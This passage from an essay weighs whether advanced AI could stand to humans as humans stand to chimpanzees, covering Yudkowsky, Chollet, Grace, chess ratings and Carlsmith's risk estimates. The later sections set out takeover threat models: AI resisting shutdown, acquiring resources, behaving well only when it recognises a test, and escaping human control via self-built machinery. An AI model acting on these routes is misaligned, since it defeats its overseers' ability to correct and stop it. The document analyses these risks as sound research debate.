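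The forum question *Are Human Brains Universal?* applies this idea to whole civilisations. It calls one mind more "powerful" than another if it can learn to solve real-world problems that the other never could, rather than just being more efficient. Human civilisation can build aircraft and rockets, which chimpanzees will never do unless they evolve into something smarter. The questioner sees no equally useful achievement that would be possible for a superintelligence but not for human civilisation, if humans had the lifetime of the universe to attempt it without help from human-level AI.

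The questioner grants that a machine could have a far larger working memory, follow many lines of thought at once and use abstractions too big for a human brain. It could probably also solve problems that would otherwise occupy mathematicians for centuries. But to the questioner, this still feels smaller than the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

The distinction between power and efficiency works for idealised computers because, unlike civilisations, they never run out of time. Suppose that solving a problem takes 150 yes-or-no decisions and only one combination works. A civilisation that tested a billion combinations a second would need more than 10^28 years to try them all, long after the last stars have burned out. A mind with a concept that showed which decisions mattered might finish in an afternoon. The civilisation could solve the problem in principle but never would in practice,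 so a large enough difference in efficiency is also a difference in power.

Yudkowsky argues against the analogy with computers. Many people have tried and failed to learn linear algebra, and he thinks some probably never could. If such a person were immortal and never got bored, they could follow written rules on an endless paper tape to simulate a machine that simulated John von Neumann. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person moving the symbols still wouldn't. An immortal mouse would also be over the Church-Turing threshold, so that threshold can't separate humans from chimpanzees.

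The paper tape example rebuts the argument that humans must be at the top because they can simulate any computer, but it doesn't show that any mind has more general concepts than humans do. To support that further claim, Yudkowsky points out that some people grasp linear algebra and others don't, and imagines a mind that could rewrite its own code to suit each problem. But people may fail at linear algebra because of bad teaching or some impairment, and the self-rewriting mind is hypothetical. One of Chollet's examples, packing shapes in four dimensions, is probably better evidence of room for improvement, since nearly everyone is helpless at it.

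### The village idiot and Einstein

Another argument for further steps starts from how close together humans seem to be in intelligence. Vinding quotes a scale that gives Einstein 100, an average person 98, the "village idiot" 90, a chimpanzee 60 and a rat 30. Future AI might score hundreds of points more than Einstein. People who use such scales often conclude that AI will pass through the human range almost before anyone notices. The numbers don't come from any measurement. Humans are usually placed so close together because their brains have nearly the same design.

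Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that the similarity of two designs is very little evidence of how quickly someone starting from scratch could progress from the performance of one to that of the other. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. Someone building a car from scratch might think that once it matched the slowest rocket car, it would soon match the fastest. But the slow rocket car may only have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix because nearly all the design work is already in the car. The home-made car might need two centuries of development to reach the same speed.

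Differences in intelligence between people may arise in a similar way. Harmful mutations keep appearing and natural selection keeps removing them, so human intelligence would vary even if a better brain were very hard to design. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living person's. AI became more capable than dead humans long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it would soon surpass living ones.

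One reader suggested that computers might quickly become better examples of their own design. Grace replied that in a field where people work hard, it would be strange to have an excellent design and only broken copies of it. But GPT-6 Astra, as described earlier, did far better on unfamiliar games once testers changed the software around it. Evidently a good model can perform far below its potential until someone finds a better way to run it.

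Grace's objection is about how fast AI will cross the human range. She agrees that AI far beyond human abilities is likely, but doesn't think the similarity of human brains helps to show it.

Another reader suspected that general intelligence is of little use until it gets close to the human level. Grace replied that, if so, she would expect some animals to have none and others to have a lot, as with flight. Animals seemed to her to cover a whole range of intelligence instead, though she wasn't sure. If she is right, human ancestors are less likely to have crossed a single threshold of usefulness, and the case for a one-time gain in generality is weaker.

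### How much room is there above the best human?

The Elo scale in chess can rate beginners, champions and machines alike, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. Vinding puts an early beginner at 300, an expert at 2000 to 2199, and Magnus Carlsen's peak, the highest rating any human has achieved, at 2882. He cites estimates that the best possible player would have about 3600. By these figures, Carlsen is nearly 2,600 points above a beginner and only about 700 below the best possible player. Computers first beat human novices in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, when they had a million times more computing power.

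Chess programs have since passed 3600. According to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), Lc0 was the first program on that list to do so, with a rating of 3610 after 297 games. CCRL (2026), a group that rates programs by playing them against each other, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in fast games of ordinary chess. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (18th July)*, Banks rates its successor, Stockfish 18, at 3827 in games from varied starting positions. In *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (28th February)*, Banks rates Stockfish 18 at 4103 in Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row.

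These figures differ so much because a rating only compares a player with others on the same list. Pohl (2026), who also tests chess programs, calls his ratings "Celo", for computer Elo, because programs at this level have no realistic human rating. The lists therefore don't strictly prove that a program has passed 3600 on Carlsen's scale, but they make 3600 a doubtful ceiling, especially as programs are still improving. Stockfish's developers report a gain of up to 46 points from version 17 to version 18.

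Newer estimates of the ceiling are higher. The University at Buffalo lecture notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025) assume that Stockfish 17 could score at least 25 per cent against any possible opponent. By the Elo formula, no player could then be more than about 200 points stronger, which the notes take to mean a rating in the 3800s at most. They suggest a range of 3500 to 4000 for perfect play. The same reasoning gives a limit of about 3980 if we start from CCRL's rating of 3792 for Stockfish 17.1. The 25 per cent assumption is plausible, but nobody can test it without a perfect opponent. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, guesses a ceiling of about 4000 because he thinks a strong enough player could always force a draw.

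The table shows what these ceilings would mean for Carlsen if all the ratings were on one scale, counting a win as one point and a draw as half a point.

| Rating of perfect play | Carlsen's distance from it | Carlsen's expected points from 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| 3600 | 718 | 16 |
| 3800 | 918 | 5 |
| 4000 | 1,118 | 1.6 |

Even with a ceiling of 4000, the distance from beginner to Carlsen is more than twice the distance from Carlsen to perfect play, so Vinding's main point about the width of the human range in chess still holds. His claim that the best human is about as far above an expert as below perfect play is true only for the lower ceiling.

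Chess is a poor model for many other problems, however, because the best possible result is often a draw. About three quarters of Stockfish 17.1's games on the CCRL list were drawn. Elo ratings depend only on results, so they can't measure how much better one player understands a drawn position than another. There is no reason to expect medicine or engineering to have a ceiling at a similar distance above the best human. Computers took four decades to get from novice to champion at chess, but that is also a weak guide to the speed of AI research today, which is far better funded.

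### The strongest case against a repeat

Yudkowsky combines the arguments for one-time gains into the strongest opposing case he can make. On this view, most of the human advantage comes from large numbers of people sharing knowledge. To the extent that individual humans are smarter than chimpanzees, it is because they crossed a threshold of abstraction that lets some of them learn linear algebra, and no similar thresholds remain. Together these gains leave little of the difference to be explained by larger brains or better algorithms, so there is no reason to expect either to lift an AI as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees.

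Yudkowsky adds that the case would be stronger if human-level thinking were enough to understand nearly everything useful in the physical universe, because a more general mind would then have little to gain from its extra generality. People do seem able to understand every future technology they can imagine. He doesn't consider this strong evidence, and one reason to agree is that people are unlikely to imagine technologies they couldn't understand.

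*Are Human Brains Universal?* questions that reasoning because people can describe many problems they can't solve. Someone can write down an unproved theorem exactly, for example, but it is harder to describe an invention that depends on an idea nobody has had. No one in 1700 could have asked for a nuclear reactor, because no one knew that atoms had nuclei.

Yudkowsky responds to the combined case by arguing that every gain is in some sense a one-time gain. The steam engine can't be invented twice, but other inventions followed it. He readily believes that human ancestors crossed important thresholds, but is less willing to believe that such a young species is 99 per cent of the way across one, rather than 10 per cent or 0.03 per cent. He is extremely sceptical that no large thresholds remain.

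The steam engine shows that a step can be unrepeatable without being the last of its kind, so calling a step "one-time" doesn't imply a limit. But the example isn't evidence that another large step exists. The percentages don't help either, because nobody knows where the far side of the threshold is, and Yudkowsky himself says that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute such claims.

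His argument is stronger when he lists abilities that humans lack, such as expanding onto new hardware and carrying out very long chains of reasoning without error. Engineers already know how to build these abilities, since ordinary computers do billions of exact steps in a row and their owners can move a program to a larger machine. It is still unknown whether adding them to a general intelligence would change what it can understand, or would mostly let it do human kinds of thinking faster and on a larger scale.

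## Would more intelligent AI stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees?

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends mostly on human decisions. People could end up in the same position if they build machines much more intelligent than themselves. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this the gorilla problem. In a passage quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), he writes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally created the human lineage about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The same argument applies to chimpanzees.

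In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that intelligence gives humans power over other species and that humans will build machines with superhuman intelligence. He concludes that humans will then have to keep power forever over something more powerful than themselves. He uses "power" to mean the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) quotes AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's remark that less intelligent things don't have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. Exceptions, such as babies getting their parents out of bed at night, depend on what the more intelligent party wants.

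### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2017 Chollet published an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI slightly better than people at designing AI designs a better one, which designs a better one still. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

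Chollet argued that a brain isn't intelligent on its own. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it is built for a body with hands and a movable head. Children who grow up without human company don't develop human abilities, and a clever person raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". If intelligence alone gave people power, those with extraordinary IQs would have taken over the world. In his view, most human problem-solving ability is in civilisation, with its books and tools, and AI systems will contribute to it too.

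Yudkowsky's usual answer is that the same reasoning would prove that humans can't be far more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their bodies and surroundings, and even the cleverest don't build rockets, but humans still reached the Moon. He also explains why human geniuses don't mark the limit of what is possible. A complex new ability needs many genes that work together. If it needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the individual genes. Einstein's brain therefore can't have had much machinery that other human brains lack, but an AI could.

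The evidence from isolated children is also weaker than it looks. The part of the brain that handles vision doesn't develop properly without light, but light doesn't contain the instructions for seeing. Our ancestors grew up with both light and other people, so there was no selection for brains that could develop without them. An AI might need much less contact with others. AlphaGo learned from records of human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human players after three days of playing only against itself. Go is an unusually easy case, because a program can play millions of games inside a computer, while a new drug or a political campaign needs trials in the real world.

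Yudkowsky's reply is effective against the claim that dependence on a body and a culture keeps every mind near the human level. It doesn't show that human power comes from individual brains, and one of his own examples suggests otherwise. Someone in 1517 who saw the design for an air conditioner wouldn't have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because it relies on a connection between pressure and temperature that nobody then knew about. This illustrates well how a superior opponent could win by means its victims wouldn't foresee. But people in 1517 had the same kind of brain as people in 2017, so the difference came from accumulated knowledge, as Chollet would expect.

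They also disagree about whether one mind could outdo a civilisation. Yudkowsky cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters. So large numbers don't always make up for a difference in skill. But the rules allowed each side only one move at a time, while in a real conflict thousands of people can do different things at once.

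### Chimpanzees and leopards

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that the human-chimpanzee comparison is a sample of one. If greater intelligence generally brought control, chimpanzees should dominate the leopards and lions they live among. The author, who claims no expertise, believes that these predators kill chimpanzees fairly often, and knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the local ecosystem. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) similarly notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Carlsmith calls the argument from chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight".

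These cases show that a large difference in intelligence isn't enough for control. The post's author suggests that humans have crossed some qualitative divide, and considers it an open question whether there is another between humans and AI. Readers suggested several things that might have set humans apart, including weapons better than any animal's natural ones, artificial shelter with stored food, and the accumulation of knowledge over generations. If it was accumulating knowledge, that may have been a one-time gain.

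Early humans were probably more powerful than chimpanzees, although one reader quoted the writer David Chapman as saying that they were no more powerful for hundreds of thousands of years. People with fire and spears could drive off a leopard, and another reader pointed out that early *Homo sapiens* already depended on elaborate ways of preparing food. But those people could not have decided whether chimpanzees survived as a species. If they were about as intelligent as people today, the gap in intelligence existed for a very long time before it gave humans control.

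AI might not face such a long delay. It can start with the knowledge humans have already written down, and readers of the post listed other advantages. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, but a computer could copy an artificial one in minutes. One system could be an expert in every field and notice that a result in chemistry solves a problem in medicine, a connection that might otherwise take years to find. The post's author replied, much as Vinding might, that humans already pass on knowledge and AI would only do it better.

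Speed is perhaps the best answer to this, because it could create a large gap without any new kind of thinking. One reader imagined being awake for only one day a month while everyone else carried on. After a few waking days, the world would be hard to follow. This is like facing opponents who think about 30 times as fast and so do ten years of thinking in four months. The reader noted that the comparison holds only if fast AI systems are active throughout the world.

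Thinking faster also doesn't make crops grow or concrete set any sooner. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times as fast but who can't run physical experiments any faster. He guesses they might speed up progress by a factor of only 50, which would still be a huge advantage.

### Does the argument need a single scale?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014. According to MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, he accused Bostrom of treating intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a "one-dimensional value". MIRI replied that this overstates Bostrom's claim. Whatever Bostrom meant, it may be unclear what "more intelligent than humans" means if abilities vary along many dimensions, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue.

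Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, calls the phrase meaningless for this reason. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are then not smarter than chimpanzees, but that would not help the chimpanzees. The memory claim is doubtful, since people who practised matched the chimpanzee Ayumu, but the reply works with any other ability in which chimpanzees surpass humans.

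Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar answer in "Is 'intelligence' a simple scalar quantity?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that intelligence isn't a scalar, a quantity that a single number can express, and accept that more hardware may not always make an AI smarter and that greater intelligence may not always bring more power. But they argue that animal intelligence isn't a scalar either, and there is still a "clear and qualitative gap" between humans and chimpanzees. They think a similar gap could open between AI and humans.

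Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet includes a simple example of how one mind can be more general than another even if neither is general in an absolute sense. Three predictors watch a series of coin tosses. The first always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent. The second uses Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the probability of heads after M heads and N tails as:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

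The second predictor uses Laplace's rule, which gives heads a 50 per cent chance before the first toss and about 67 per cent after 150 heads and 75 tails. If the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the second predictor will do about as well as the first after a couple of hundred tosses. If it lands heads only 7 per cent of the time, the second will do far better. The third predictor is a person, who can also notice that a sequence such as heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails keeps repeating. Laplace's rule would settle on one third for heads without detecting the pattern.

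These predictors are easy to rank because each can learn almost everything the one before it can, and more. That isn't true of a chimpanzee, a person and a language model.

The argument about control therefore depends on a claim about which abilities matter, not on a single scale of intelligence. We know the gap between humans and chimpanzees was large enough for control because humans ended up in charge. Predicting the same for AI requires naming the decisive abilities in advance. Carlsmith names scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy.

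An AI's lead in some of these might not be enough if humans could exploit its weaknesses in others, as less skilled players did with OpenAI Five. Chimpanzees can't look for human weaknesses in this way, and we can't infer from a "qualitative gap" alone whether people could do so against a superhuman AI.

### What turns ability into control

Control also depends on what the AI is trying to do. Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun have argued that machines won't try to dominate anyone unless people build that goal into them. Russell replies that no such goal is necessary. A machine pursuing almost any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off. It may also have a reason to acquire resources.

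This is a good argument about systems that carry out long plans, but it applies less well to a program that answers one question and stops. Russell thinks the problem is avoidable. He blames the usual practice of giving machines a fixed objective, and proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. Such an AI might be far more intelligent than humans without taking control from them.

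An AI that did want control would need access to computers, energy and people or machines that could act for it. Humans control nearly all of these at the start. Russell compares the hope of simply switching off a superintelligent AI to the hope of beating AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. The comparison is fair if the AI can anticipate its opponents and act against them, but Go starts with an empty board, so neither player has the advantage in resources that humans would have. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to design proteins for any purpose could build its own molecular machinery and stop depending on the human economy. That would remove much of the human advantage, although the AI would first have to get someone to make the proteins.

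A reader of the forum post used the Hawk-Dove game, a biological model of conflict, to explain why the stronger or smarter side doesn't always win everything. Hawks fight over a prize, while Doves share it with other Doves and give way to Hawks. Suppose the prize is worth 4 points, and the loser of a fight is injured and loses 10 points.

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk's average score | −3 | 4 |
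| Dove's average score | 0 | 2 |

When 40 per cent of the population are Hawks, both strategies average 1.2 points, so neither can spread. If an injury subtracts only 2 points, two Hawks average 1 point each when they meet, and being a Hawk is always better.

Peace in this model depends on how much damage a fight would do. Chimpanzees can injure a person but can't do serious harm to humanity, so they have almost no bargaining power. Humans who could still shut down data centres would have some, even against a more intelligent AI. The same reader noted that a less intelligent player can win by making a threat it can't take back, like a driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws away the steering wheel. But the threat is useless if the opponent can disable it, and a more intelligent opponent might be good at that.

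Carlsmith breaks the route to disaster into six claims about the period to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands how power works and outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power.
2. People have strong incentives to build such systems.
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use.
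4. Some of the systems that people use seek power in ways that do great damage.
5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

He put the probability of all six claims at about 5 per cent in 2021 and raised it to over 10 per cent in 2022. If every claim were equally likely given the ones before it, each would have a probability of about 61 per cent for the total to be 5 per cent, and about 68 per cent for the total to be 10. So someone can think each claim more likely than not and still think the disaster improbable, though a 10 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment is still alarming.

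### Differences between AI and early humans

Humans have some advantages over AI that apes never had over humans, but AI also has some that early humans lacked.

| | Apes facing humans | Humans facing advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Influence over the new mind | None | Developers choose its training and can test it |
| Starting position | Neither side had farms, factories or governments | Humans own the computers and power stations |
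| Time needed to produce another expert | 20 to 30 years | Possibly minutes, by copying |
| Speed of thought | Probably similar | AI could be much faster |
| Knowledge at the start | Humans had to accumulate it | AI learns from human writing |

Carlsmith thinks the most important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape many features of the AI they build. But people could shape many of an AI's features without being able to choose its goals. Carlsmith finds the similarities between evolution and modern AI training "somewhat sobering", and leaves open whether developers will have enough control to get what they want.

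Developers can also run the same AI in thousands of invented situations to see what it does, and they can examine its internal numbers. No ape could do either to a human. But the tests would miss a system that behaved well only when it recognised a test, and nobody can yet reliably read an AI's intentions from its internal numbers.

Humans can also prepare institutions in advance, whereas the apes had no laws and no warning. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats AI as a new kind of actor in society and recommends checks and balances that let four kinds of actor limit each other's power. These institutions will help only if humans can notice when an AI breaks the rules and still have the means to stop it.

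On the other side, Carlsmith cites Bostrom's comparison of brains and computer hardware. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor can tick two billion times, roughly ten million times as often. Signals also travel about a million times as fast through optical cables as through nerves. These ratios show that the speed of the human brain isn't a physical limit. An AI wouldn't necessarily think a million times as fast as a person, though, because a processor does very little in one tick and a large model needs an enormous number of operations to produce a sentence.

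Copying may matter more than speed. A million copies of a capable AI could work on different tasks without each needing years of schooling, as long as someone supplied the computers. If the copies shared the same goals, they might coordinate better than a human government or company does. Copies with different instructions might compete, and humans could then use some of them to monitor others.

### Does general intelligence help a species survive?

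Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, accepts that general intelligence has made humans dominant but doubts that it helps a species last. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Studies of mass extinctions find that survival depended on traits such as small bodies and a varied diet, and none lists intelligence among those traits. He also cites a 2016 study which found that mammals with larger brains faced a higher risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

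The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because they are a group of species and *Homo sapiens* is only one. Klotz also concedes that we see only the lineages that survived, and that no animal in past mass extinctions was intelligent enough to prevent one. Humans might be able to prevent one by deflecting an asteroid.

His stronger argument is that general intelligence creates dangers of its own. Humans took a long time to develop farming, but only another 10,000 years to develop nuclear weapons. An AI able to change the world faster than it could predict the consequences might cause a catastrophe even if it shared human goals.

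None of this weakens the argument about control, because a species can decide the fate of others without lasting long itself. But it adds another danger to the gorilla problem, since gorillas and chimpanzees would suffer in a nuclear war between humans even if neither side wished them harm.
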